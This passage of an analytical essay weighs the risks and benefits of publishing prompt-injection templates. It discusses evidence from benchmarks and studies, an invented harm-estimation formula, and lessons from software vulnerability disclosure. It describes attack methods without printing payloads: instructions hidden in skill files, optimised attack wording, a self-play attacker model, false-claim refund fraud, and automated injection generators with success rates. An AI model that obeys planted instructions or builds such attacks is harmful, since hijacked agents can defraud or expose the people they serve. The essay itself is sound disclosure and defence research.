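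At least one of the tools uses a method that researchers had predicted criminals would adopt. The idea may have spread from research to crime, but this is not evidence that anyone copied a published template. The advertisements also do not show that the tools work or that anyone has bought them. Proofpoint doubts whether an agent would process the text in one of the PDFs as intended, and it had not seen criminals use injected emails regularly or on a large scale.

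Proofpoint suspects that criminals have had little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Google's similar explanation is that attacking AI systems used to be difficult, and a hijacked system often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions reliably. Google expects injections to become more common and more sophisticated as agents grow more capable and attackers automate their work.

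The reasoning behind such forecasts is sound, though companies that sell security products benefit from making them. If attackers have ignored published templates mainly because agents were not yet worth attacking, their past behavior is a poor guide to what they will do later. A template published today will still be available when agents become more attractive targets.

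## Testing the claim that similar examples are already public

Researchers who publish injections often argue that similar examples are already public, so theirs give attackers nothing new. This is sometimes right, but a release can share its general idea with public material and still contain the one part an attacker was missing. A reviewer therefore needs to ask exactly what is similar.

### The argument at its strongest

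Rossi, Michel and colleagues (2024) give an early version of the argument in *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. They collected injections from research papers, online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and sorted 17 examples into ten classes. They argue that their paper carries little risk because none of the injections was new and a simple Google search would typically turn up the exact text almost immediately.

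When those facts hold, the argument is strong. Withholding the examples barely hinders an attacker who can find the same wording elsewhere in a minute, but it makes defenders search for it.

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) is an even clearer case from a neighbouring field. Its 1,554 prompts ask a model to write malicious software. They are direct requests for testing whether a model refuses, not injections, but publishing them raises the same question. The researchers created no new malware, and every prompt came from one of four published benchmarks, so the prompts would still be available without the bank.

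More injection text is also public now. Khodayari and colleagues have released the roughly 15,300 injections they found on live systems, without the site addresses.

Neither Rossi and colleagues nor Young and Moody relied entirely on the argument. Rossi and colleagues printed only one example prompt, but their appendix lists sources for the rest, so the omission can't have delayed anyone for long. Young and Moody planned to publish their code and labels openly but to give the prompt text only to researchers who apply for it.

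The 2024 argument is also narrower than it first appears, because 13 of the 17 examples are direct injections. The researchers chose not to test the indirect ones, partly because testing them could have left harmful text on a public page. They add that developers were fixing these weaknesses quickly and that some of the prompts they found had stopped working. Public prompts that no longer work are poor substitutes for new, working ones.

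### Is the wording public, or only the idea?

A reviewer can ask the author for a link to the existing text. If the author can only point to a paper describing the same kind of attack, the idea is public but the wording may not be.

Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tested how well attacks work when they are rebuilt from published descriptions. Earlier papers had reported success rates of 42% to 98% against agents that operate a browser or a whole computer. Many of those papers did not release the attack text, which in some cases software had refined by trial and error. Saban wrote new templates by hand from the descriptions and tried them on browser agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The templates failed in all 140 valid runs, so the true success rate for such attacks is probably no more than 2.6%.

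Saban concludes that the earlier attacks worked mainly because of their optimised wording. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from improvements in the models. In Anthropic's browser tests, the success rate fell from 49.36% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% on Sonnet 4.6, so the original attacks might also fail on the newer models. Outsiders can't easily check this, because four of the six papers Saban audited used both unreleased attack text and a target model that is no longer available.

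The results for coding agents were very different. Saban hid attacks in skill files, which tell a coding agent how to do a type of task. One handwritten method succeeded in all 40 runs on Sonnet 4.6, and the best method on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 79 of 100. A person who knows the general idea can evidently write a working attack of this kind without optimising it.

Even so, the other two methods Saban tried on Sonnet 4.6 failed in all 80 of their runs. All three relied on the same public idea of planting instructions in a skill file. Publishing the version that works saves an attacker the trouble of identifying it.

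Saban recommends that researchers release their optimised text, or the model that generates it, because nobody can reproduce the results from a description. If reproducing an attack requires its exact wording, then releasing that wording adds something even when the idea was already public.

### Is the whole combination public?

An injection's wording, the document that carries it and the tool it relies on may each be public without anyone having shown that they work together. Suppose a blog post contains a persuasive payment request and, according to a product's manual, its assistant reads invoices and can make payments. A researcher who shows that this wording, placed in an invoice, makes this assistant pay has added information that was in neither source. The reviewer should therefore ask for a single public example that combines all three parts.

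*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) presents a benchmark of injections that depend on a trigger, and argues that releasing its templates would add only marginal risk because others have already demonstrated this kind of attack in the wild. Yet its authors are withholding the dataset, the attack generator and all details about particular systems until every affected vendor has had notice and time to make a fix. The two positions are consistent because the text that works against a particular commercial product is not public, even though the kind of attack is.

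The Cline attacker also had public techniques to draw on, but still appears to have copied the text Khan had tailored to that project.

Saban's results also suggest that a template's success rate in one carrier is a poor predictor of its success in another. The same two models resisted every valid attack on a web page but often followed instructions in a skill file. Saban attributes the difference to the carrier and to uneven safety training. The attack texts and the scoring method also differed, so the carrier may not explain all of it. Still, a public web-page template is weak evidence that an equally effective skill-file attack is already available.

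### What a release can add to public text

A release can help attackers even if all its attack text is already public, for example by ranking the attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about one in 31. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones.

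An attacker with an unsorted collection of public attack attempts would waste most of their effort. Labels showing which attacks had beaten the most robust models would let the attacker start with the few most likely to work elsewhere. A reviewer should therefore check whether the release includes success rates or logs for individual attacks, and whether anyone had already published them.

Collecting scattered material in one place can also help attackers. *MechAudit-40* (2026) evaluates 40 ways of attacking language models in one framework, and its ethics section acknowledges that this "concentrates techniques that were previously distributed" and could make harmful attacks easier to reproduce. The project keeps its working harmful material in a restricted part of the release. *SoK* (2025), which merges public collections of prompts for bypassing safety rules, also acknowledges that its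 release could make misuse easier.

Neither work measures how much effort a ready-made collection saves an attacker. The saving is probably small for someone who needs one attack and larger for someone who wants to run hundreds automatically. It also depends on how much sorting the compiler has done. Young and Moody started with 17,175 prompts and used a panel of five language models to help pick out those that ask for working code. That sorting is useful, but the labels are in the open part of the release, and Young and Moody note that researchers could use them to rebuild a companion set of 388 prompts from its public source. If the same is true of the main bank, restricting the text will not delay a determined attacker for long. The labels describe only what each prompt asks for, however, so they don't show which prompts succeed most often.

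A program that automates attacks is harder to defend as "already public" than individual examples are. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests programs that detect injections and argues that the work adds no exposure beyond what the public detectors and datasets already created. The detectors are public, and earlier papers had discussed similar weaknesses, but the release also includes a program that rewrites injections so that detectors miss them. The author describes this program as deliberately weak. That is a good reason to expect little harm from it, but it is a different defence from prior publication, and a reviewer would need to test it separately.

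The same applies to generators that turn public cases into new variants, including the one from Chang and colleagues, who acknowledge its dual-use risks.

Testing the new example and the closest public one on the same models, with the same mock tools, can settle many of these questions. If the two perform about equally, the result supports the claim. If the new one does much better, the two are not similar in the way that matters to an attacker.

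### Estimating the added harm

A simple formula shows where the "already public" argument fits into a publication decision:

added harm = A × (P1 − P0) × S × L

- A is the number of would-be attackers who see the release.
- P1 is the chance that each of them builds an attack with the release.
- P0 is the chance that each of them builds one without it.
- S is the attack's success rate.
- L is the loss from each success.

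The formula assumes that everyone who builds an attack tries it once. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| | Generic template | Payload for an unfixed product |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers (A) | 200 | 20 |
| Chance of building an attack with the release (P1) | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Chance without it (P0) | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Success rate (S) | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Loss per success (L) | $5,000 | $50,000 |
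| **Added harm** | **$400** | **$392,000** |

The generic template leads to four extra attacks (200 × 0.02). At a 2% success rate, those attacks produce 0.08 extra successes, or $400. The product payload has a tenth of the audience but leads to 9.8 extra attacks and 7.84 extra successes, or $392,000.

The second total is 980 times the first. The success rate is 40 times as high, the change in the chance of building an attack is 24.5 times as large, and the loss per success is 10 times as large, but the audience is one-tenth the size.

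The claim that similar examples are already public is a claim about P0. If attackers can easily find something equally useful elsewhere, P0 equals P1 and publication adds no harm, however large the other numbers are. Public wording raises P0 much less for the product payload, because most would-be attackers still don't know that the product is vulnerable or how to reach it.

The generic estimate is fragile because it depends on a small difference between two guesses. The added harm rises from $400 to $1,400 if P0 is 0.25 instead of 0.30, and falls to zero if P0 is 0.32. Nobody can estimate these chances to within two percentage points. The product estimate is steadier, since even a tenfold increase in P0, to 0.10, only lowers the total to $320,000.

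Researchers have better evidence about the success rate, which varies widely. In the competition, it ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model, which would put the generic template's added harm between $100 and $1,700. At the 79% that Saban's best skill-file method reached on GPT-5.4, the added harm would be $15,800. Outside a test, an attacker's success rate may be lower than any of these, because the target may never read the text.

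Estimates of the audience and the loss are mostly guesswork. A repository's download count doesn't show how many downloaders are attackers. The loss depends partly on what the attacker chooses to do. The program installed through Cline, for example, was harmless.

Even so, the comparison between the two cases is fairly robust. If the generic estimate were 100 times too low, the template would add $40,000, still only about a tenth of the product payload's total. A reviewer can therefore use the formula to tell very different releases apart without trusting either dollar figure.

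Assuming that each attacker makes only one attempt could make a generic template look too safe. Sending the same text to another inbox takes almost no effort. If each attacker using the generic template made 980 independent attempts, the template would add as much harm as the product payload would with one attempt per attacker.

The other is that the formula ignores any help the release gives to people who would have attacked anyway. In the generic case, 60 of the 200 would build an attack without the template. If the release also improves the wording, the success rate needs two values, S1 with the release and S0 without it:

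added harm = A × (P1 × S1 − P0 × S0) × L

If the release raises the success rate from 2% to 4%, the expected number of successes rises from 1.2 to 2.56, and the added harm is $6,800 instead of $400. This calculation suits a ranked collection or a library of optimised attacks, which may mainly make existing attackers more effective.

### How automated attackers change the estimate

If a language model can write a good injection on request, attackers have less need for published ones. This raises P0, and publishing generic wording may add less harm.

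The best evidence comes from *GPT-Red*, a July 2026 OpenAI paper by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues. They used self-play, training an attacker model against a group of defender models that learned at the same time. The attacker earned rewards for successful injections, and the defenders earned them for resisting injections and finishing their original tasks.

The researchers then tested several attackers against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the public competition. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human competitors when asked to write a single attack. It did better when it could test its drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that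 GPT-Red would not.

Most attackers can't use GPT-Red itself. OpenAI keeps it separate from the models it deploys, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company will not release it. Almost no one could build an equivalent, since training GPT-Red used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. A reviewer therefore shouldn't use the 84% figure to set P0 for ordinary criminals.

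This argument is less convincing against the GPT-5.5 result, which needed no special training. An outsider might not get the same performance, because commercial models may refuse to write attacks and their providers can close accounts. But an attacker needs only one capable model that will write them.

Cheap automation can fail, however. Saban ran a simple automated attacker from a public code release against Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It altered random strings of text and kept whatever worked best, with up to five attempts for each combination of task and template. The 100 runs cost about $10, and all of them failed. Saban rightly doesn't treat this as evidence that a better attacker or a larger budget would fail too.

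P0 therefore differs greatly between attackers. A skilled team that can build something like SIR may gain little from a generic template, while a novice with $10 may gain more. Running the formula separately for each group and adding the results makes sense because a single average P0 would hide the people the release helps most.

Automation can also raise P1, because software can use published attacks as a starting point, much as SIR used its library of principles. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that automation raises P0 for the generic template from 0.30 to 0.60, and that automation combined with the template raises P1 to 0.70. The added harm is then $2,000, five times the original figure, even though attackers without the template succeed far more often than before.

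Automated writing is a weaker substitute for the release when a payload targets a particular product. In one test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its malicious goals, including changing a price and cancelling another customer's order. But the researchers had given it a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. A stranger would usually have to obtain that information, and a published proof of concept could supply much of it. Even if automation raised P0 for the product payload from 0.01 to 0.20, the added harm would still be $240,000.

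Automated attacks also help developers train more resistant models, which lowers the success rate of published attacks. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues replayed the competition's human-written attacks on the new model and, after correcting one scoring error, found that all of them failed. GPT-Red's success rate in the competition scenarios fell below 4%.

Those gains don't protect people who still use older models. Attacks from GPT-Red's training succeeded up to nearly twice as often on some earlier GPT-5 models. A reviewer who estimates S from the newest model alone may therefore underestimate the harm to people who haven't upgraded.

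## Judging what defenders gain from publication

The calculation of added harm has so far counted only the ways a release helps attackers, but a release can also reduce harm if it leads developers to build agents that resist more attacks. Authors often cite this benefit without explaining how it would happen. In *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) reviewed papers on 15 prototypes that use language models for hacking. Ten prototypes had public code, and 60% of the papers justified the work by saying it helps defenders prepare. But only three papers gave concrete advice on detecting such attacks or built suggested fixes into the prototype, and three more mentioned monitoring what the model does.

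### What public cases let defenders do

Public cases let other people check a result. For example, Saban rebuilt browser attacks from descriptions. Anyone who had the original text of those attacks could run it on newer models and see whether it still works.

Public benchmarks also make it possible to compare defences. If two companies each report that their product blocks 95% of attacks, the figures are hard to compare if each company chose its own attacks. A public benchmark gives both the same test, but the companies can also tune their products to it. A defence can then do well on published text and badly on new attacks, as the adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B showed. A public benchmark is therefore more useful for identifying bad defences than for confirming that a defence works.

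Developers can use public cases to train detectors or the agents themselves, but more cases do not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a bigger collection may contain one attack repeated many times. An author who claims a training benefit should therefore count templates as well as cases. For example, StakeBench's 264 cases come from 22 templates.

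Finally, a company can run public cases against its own agent. Published averages are a poor substitute because results depend on the particular model and agent, as they did in StakeBench. Many companies seem to have little idea of their exposure. In *First Public Confirmation of Threat Actors Targeting AI Systems* (2026), Bargury writes that he spent a year asking people whether they would know if someone targeted their AI systems, and almost all said no. Some told him that the threats existed only in the imagination of red teams, the specialists who attack a system to test it. This was an informal poll. A company that sees its own agent follow a planted instruction will find the threat harder to dismiss.

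### Are injections like secret software flaws?

The security researcher Susanna Cox argued in November 2025 that publishing successful injections helps only attackers. This account of her argument relies on Miessler (2025), who quotes it at length in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* in order to answer it. Cox holds that nobody can patch these attacks. A developer who hardens a system against 50,000 prompts still leaves nearly infinite variants, she says, and an attacker can revise one published prompt until it works. She concludes that anyone who keeps a public library of test prompts is endangering every client they have ever had.

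Miessler restates this as saying that prompt injections are more like zero-days than Metasploit modules. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before a fix exists, and security researchers broadly agree that nobody should publish one immediately. Metasploit is a public toolkit of ready-made attacks that defenders also use for testing.

He rejects the comparison with zero-days for several reasons. Defenders build better controls when they understand how attacks work, and a control that removes 50% to 90% of the risk is worth having even if it never reaches 100%. Capable attackers already know how to build systems that combine and revise prompts automatically. The practitioners he knows don't release prompts that worked on clients, though they may share the general technique.

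Cox's point about endless variants partly undermines her conclusion, because an attacker has less need of any particular published prompt if working prompts are plentiful. Her better point is that attackers can start from a published prompt, which fits SIR's results with a library of earlier discoveries.

Miessler's evidence is thin in places. He gives no source for the 50% to 90% range. He also cites research in which his AI system had dozens of agents argue each side of the question, with results he describes as mixed. His claim about capable attackers has little bearing on novices. But he draws a good distinction between a test library and the prompts that beat a client, and he and Cox seem to agree about those prompts.

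The formula for added harm helps to show how much partial defences can achieve. In the version with two success rates, publication adds no harm when:

S1 = S0 × P0 ÷ P1

Here S1 includes the effect of any improvement in defences. The invented numbers from the earlier example give very different break-even points.

| | Generic template | Payload for an unfixed product |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without the release (S0) | 2% | 80% |
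| Break-even success rate with it (S1) | 1.875% | 1.6% |
| Reduction needed to break even | 6.25% | 98% |

Publishing the generic template would prevent $2,800 of harm overall even with a 50% reduction, the bottom of Miessler's range. Publishing the product payload would add $32,000 of harm even with a 90% reduction, the top of the range. Miessler's argument therefore holds for generic text, but publishing a payload fitted to a live target would prevent harm overall only if the fix were close to complete.

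The reduction counts only if publication causes it and it comes before the attacks. An improvement that a developer would have made anyway does not support publishing. But the formula covers only attackers who see the release, and better defences also stop attackers who never saw it.

Cox herself has since published something attackers can use. *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution* (2026) sets out a method for testing AI systems that she says is "also an adversarial tool". She writes that she had warned the heads of AI security companies for more than a year, that they ignored her, and that publishing was her only way forward. She adds that adversaries have most likely used the method already, which is close to Miessler's argument. She offers a testing method and not a list of successful prompts, so this doesn't quite contradict her earlier position, but it suggests that she would accept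 giving attackers some help when private warnings have failed.

### What developers can patch

Cox's claim that nobody can fully patch prompt injection is well supported. David C recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix this problem in an ordinary program, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes David C's view that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. At a conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of the software-security organisation OWASP still called it an "unresolved problem", according to Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

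Defenders can still make some use of a published attack. Model makers can sharply lower the success rate of attacks, as Anthropic's browser tests on two versions of Claude Sonnet showed. The reduction falls short of a patch, but it makes a large difference to anyone using the model. It is weaker evidence that publication helps, because a large company can write its own attacks, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

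The people who deploy an agent can often do more to limit prompt injection than the people who train the model. David C, quoted by The Record, calls injection a "residual risk" to manage through careful design, building and operation. Cline's maintainers could remove the vulnerable automation, so they didn't need a model that could resist every injection.

Bargury had drawn a similar distinction months before Cox and Miessler's exchange. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, from April 2025, he agrees that prompt injection can't be fixed but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Cox. He argues that when a vendor blocks one reported prompt, another turns up, often the same day, and that calling the flaw "fixed" gives users a false sense of safety. He would have researchers share injections openly, as they share malware, so that people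 can see what risk they accept when they use a powerful agent. He would reserve private disclosure for mistakes in the agent's architecture, meaning what it can read, what it can do and how those parts connect.

This is the most useful of the three positions because it directs private reports to the people who can act on them. But its comparison with malware has a weakness. Bargury says defenders publicly share malware "or rather its hash", a short code computed from a file that identifies exact copies. A hash helps defenders recognise a malicious program without giving anyone the program. It would do little against an injection, because changing a single word changes the hash and may leave the attack just as effective. To test an agent, defenders need the text itself, which attackers can also use.

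The prompt and the architecture can also be hard to separate. A payload reveals part of the architecture when it names a product's tools and is written for the place where the product's agent reads strangers' messages. Publishing that payload would defeat the purpose of reporting the architecture privately. Bargury's rule works best for templates without such details.

### When knowledge favours attackers or defenders

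*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine whether publishing a piece of research will do more to help people misuse a technology or to help others prevent misuse. The paper is about AI research in general and predates the term "prompt injection", but its factors apply well to prompt-injection research.

| Factor | Applied to prompt injection |
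|---|---|
| Can attackers discover it themselves? | Skilled attackers can, and language models can draft generic text. Finding a vulnerable product takes more work. |
| Will attackers share it? | Probably. Criminal forums already carry advertisements for injection tools. |
| Will attackers read and understand it? | Easily, since most injections are in ordinary language. |
| Does it contain all they need? | A template does not. A proof of concept against a named product nearly does. |
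| Can attackers use defensive knowledge? | Often. A list of attacks that a detector misses is also a guide to evading it. |
| Would defenders know it anyway? | Large AI companies often would. Small developers and customers often would not. |
| Can defenders apply it? | Yes, but they need a test environment, while an attacker can copy the text. |
| Will more people work on solutions? | Perhaps, if the release reveals a neglected kind of agent or carrier. Another version of a familiar attack may add little. |
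| Does an effective solution exist? | Only a partial one for models, but often a good one for a particular product. |
| Can the solution spread? | A provider can update a hosted model centrally. Each operator has to change their own agent's permissions, and some people keep using old models. |

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves, a range of ability they call the "Goldilocks zone". For a generic template, this zone starts low because copying text takes almost no skill. Its upper limit is falling as language models get better at writing injections for people who can't write their own. A ranked library of attacks that beat the most robust models has a higher upper limit, since even a skilled attacker would have to spend time and money to reproduce it.

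Shevlane and Dafoe also object to a form of the "already public" argument, in which researchers sometimes say that their paper adds only a little to the existing literature or that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They would have researchers set both considerations aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is persuasive for future work, because a hundred authors could each excuse a small addition by pointing to the other 99, but less so for exact text that is already online, because changing the policy would not remove it.

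Their example of master keys is a close parallel. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up the convenience of master keys. Users of AI agents face a similar choice. The Record mentions a proposed defence against injection that its author acknowledged would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Publication can inform people about that choice, but many will accept the risk to keep the capability.

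Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their framework leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, so finding that publication would increase misuse doesn't settle whether to publish.

### What happened when researchers disclosed software flaws

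The software industry has decades of experience with disclosure. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that became public immediately with flaws that researchers first reported privately. The study used 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which watch for signs of attack.

Immediate disclosure increased the risk of a first attack, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. The total number of attacks was about the same under both methods, because attacks started and ended sooner after immediate disclosure. In their summary for the London School of Economics, Mitra and Ransbotham take the early end as a sign that disclosure also speeds up countermeasures. This inference is reasonable, but alerts record attempted attacks, not losses, so an equal number of attacks need not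 mean equal harm. The effect of immediate disclosure was stronger when researchers were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of busy security teams.

Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analyzed 473 exploited flaws and found that attackers got an average head start of 47 days when working attack code became public before a patch, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. Security teams also took longer to deal with those flaws, even after the patch came out. That counts against the idea that publishing an attack early frightens people into acting. But published code also helps companies write detection rules, so some of the apparent increase in attacks may only reflect better detection.

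Fixes can inform attackers too. Nandkumar, Arora and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined, while patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

Records of when attacks began can mistake the publication of attack code for an actual attack. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a dataset in which 2,225 of 5,620 supposed records of exploitation (40%) marked only the publication of attack code. Correcting this error reduced the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. Such errors make publication and attack appear to coincide more often than they do.

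More disclosure doesn't always bring more attacks. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to a model that finds software flaws. These firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month was 1.4% before the launch and fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. They fixed flaws as quickly as before. Anthropic chose the firms, so this was not a randomised experiment, and Mosk could not see whether users installed the fixes. The result still suggests that disclosure is fairly safe when the people who find a flaw can also repair it.

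### Where the comparison with software fails

Developers usually fix a software flaw before it becomes public. *PoCEvolve* (2026) covers 26,803 publicly catalogued flaws with patches retrievable from GitHub. For 97.1% of them, the developers had written the fix before the flaw became public, by a median of 18 days. The sample leaves out flaws with no patch, so the true share is lower, but researchers can normally expect a private report to lead to a repair. But no vendor can issue an equivalent repair for a generic injection template.

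Mitra and Ransbotham found that attacks on fully disclosed software flaws end sooner, which they attribute to firms putting countermeasures in place. But if countermeasures against a prompt injection only lower its success rate, attackers can revise the text and continue. Disclosure could then make attacks start sooner without making them end sooner. Nobody appears to have measured this for prompt injection.

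Attackers can locate a flaw in a program by comparing the versions before and after a patch, which may explain the spike that Nandkumar and colleagues found. Defenders have an advantage with models, because retraining a model to resist an attack doesn't reveal the attack's wording in the same way.

The software evidence is also becoming outdated. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers can now use language models to turn a patch into an attack almost immediately. Her team at Google, Project Zero, currently publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them to the vendor, but will shorten this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. She still sees some short-term benefit in delay, and chose a gradual change partly because vendors warned that a sudden one would expose users to unfixed flaws.

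In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) relays an account from someone whose AI agents, with only a rough idea of what a flaw involved, found it before the public patch. If hints are enough, removing the payload from a paper protects a product less than it used to, particularly when the paper still names the product and describes the attack route.

Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cites as one reason the growing chance that someone else will find the same flaw. For flaws that take longer to repair, such as those that require a change to a technical standard, Anthropic will agree a timetable with the vendor. This system works reasonably well for a product that lets an injection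 reach dangerous tools, because the vendor can remove the tools or restrict what the agent reads. Delaying publication of a generic template might give model makers time to train against it, but users would have no patch to install when the delay ended.

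## Choosing and writing the templates

No patch will follow the release of a generic template, so authors can best limit misuse when they choose and write it. They can reuse known wording, invent the products and tools, give the attack a harmless goal, use addresses that belong to nobody, and release fixed text instead of a program that generates attacks. These choices generally make a template less useful to attackers, but some also make it a worse test, which can lead developers to believe that a weak defence works.

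### Known wording

Publishing wording that is already public helps attackers less than publishing new wording, because they could have found it elsewhere. Old wording can still work, however. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), the 20 most effective templates succeeded in 5% to 15% of runs, and several of them had been public since at least 2023.

A selection of templates can also give readers new information even when the wording is already public. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a paper on a defence against injection, a coding agent tested more than 30 ways of wrapping an attacker's goal, drawing on published patterns and its own variants. The researchers kept the seven that most consistently caused unauthorised tool calls and printed them in full with a blank for the goal, so readers get the result of the search without having to run it.

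By contrast, the organisers of the public competition published only attacks that had not transferred to a closed model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks, of which they published 95. All 95 had worked on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model. The organisers had good reason to be cautious about publishing new wording, because one participant's template, with minimal changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The paper describes that template only in general terms.

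The rule protects people who use closed models better than people who run open ones. None of the benchmark's attacks on Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but 25% to 64% of them worked on other, more vulnerable models. Each of the 95 worked at least once on Qwen itself, and some may well work on other open models.

### Invented names, reserved addresses and harmless goals

Using invented products and tools in a case removes the real target and the route to it, which were the most valuable parts of the text that the Cline attacker copied. This rarely harms the test if the invented tools work like real ones. An unusual invented name also makes later copying easier to detect.

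Chen and colleagues did this on a large scale for BrowseSafe++, where 32,187 of the 38,675 injections came from live websites. They left each injection unchanged and had a language model rewrite the page around it, replacing names, contact details, brands and logos with fictional ones. A second model looked for remaining real names and web hosts, and people inspected about a tenth of the pages. The final review checked the rewritten page for real hosts and the injection for private information about third parties. Anyone copying the method should also search the injection for working web addresses, since an attacker's site may still be online.

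Email addresses in templates are easy to overlook. *Beyond Instruction Override*, the November 2026 benchmark of attacks that tamper with the user's own task, uses fictional people and records. But its printed example concerns a real Canon camera, and the user's task includes sending notices to two addresses at email.com. Naming the camera does no harm, because it doesn't give an attacker a target. The addresses are a worse choice because email.com is not reserved for examples, so someone who connected the case to a real mail tool by mistake could write to a stranger. Many of Chang and colleagues' examples use example.com, which is reserved for documentation and just as easy to use.

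Harmless goals are harder to get right, because changing the goal can change the success rate. Wang and colleagues tested this in StakeBench by varying the goal in one template that tries to make a shopping agent buy something.

| Injected goal | Success with BrowserUse | Success with NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a product from the category the user wanted | 70.83% | 79.17% |
| Buy a product from another category | 30.56% | 27.78% |
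| Do something other than buy | 5.56% | 27.78% |

If an author replaces a fraudulent purchase with a request to mention herons, the agent may resist the request more often than it would resist the fraud, because the new goal is much further from what the user asked for. The agent may also resist it less often, since a model may refuse an obvious theft but follow a harmless request. A good stand-in uses the same tool as the harmful goal and is about as close to the user's task. For an attack that changes the recipient of a payment, for example, the test could change the payment's reference note instead. Even then, the author should try both goals privately and report the difference in results.

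### Whether a case works outside its own environment

*Beyond Instruction Override* argues in its ethics statement that its 90 benchmark cases can't be used against a real system without redesign. The cases are set in a simulated office, a software project and an online marketplace. Many of the attacks contain no instruction. In one, a buyer submits evidence with a false figure, hoping the agent will refund $1,074.99 instead of the $899.99 in the marketplace's records.

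The argument is right about the exact text, since an order number and a price from an invented marketplace mean nothing in a real one. But the paper also explains much of how to do the redesign. It sets out six ways of justifying the same harmful result, such as a false rule or a false claim about what will happen next, and applies all six to the refund. The attacker knows only what an ordinary buyer or seller would know, so a dishonest customer elsewhere could follow the same plan.

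The results would also help that customer choose. One defence, which detects and removes suspected injections, cut the success rate of direct requests to 2.4%, but false claims about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time. This is among the paper's most useful findings for developers, and withholding the cases would not hide it from attackers.

Redesign may also take less work than the argument implies. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, drafted the benchmark's cases under rules the researchers had written, and they reviewed and revised each stage. A similar agent could presumably draft cases for another system.

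*METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how little effort writing injections can take. Its program, MetaPI, converts ordinary tests of what agents can do into prompt-injection tests. It first runs an agent on a task with no attack. It then searches the record for text an outsider could have written, chooses a malicious goal that the outsider has no authority to pursue, and drafts an injection. If the agent resists, the program revises the injection and tries again, for up to 12 rounds.

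MetaPI produced 183 attacks from 150 tasks in three existing benchmarks, at $0.32 to $0.39 each. Depending on the benchmark, 71% to 76% of the attacks worked at least once during revision, and the successful ones typically took three to six rounds. Each attack is tied to one task and one environment, as in the task-tampering benchmark, but anyone running the program can generate a replacement for less than 40 cents.

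That price assumes the attacker has a copy of the target. MetaPI's attack-writing model is given the user's request, a full record of the agent's normal run, the place where its text will appear, and information about how each failed attempt went wrong. An outsider attacking a company's internal assistant would have little of this. The redesign argument is therefore fairly strong for private systems but weak for open-source agents and products that anyone can sign up for and test.

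### Releasing a program instead of fixed text

A program that writes attacks is usually more useful to an attacker than the attacks it has already written, because the attacker can use it on new targets and it doesn't go out of date as quickly. Authors should give a separate justification for releasing it.

Chang and colleagues don't do so, although they concede that techniques for constructing injections "could also be repurposed for adversarial use". They conclude that the benefits outweigh this risk, and plan to release the generated cases, the generator and its prompts together.

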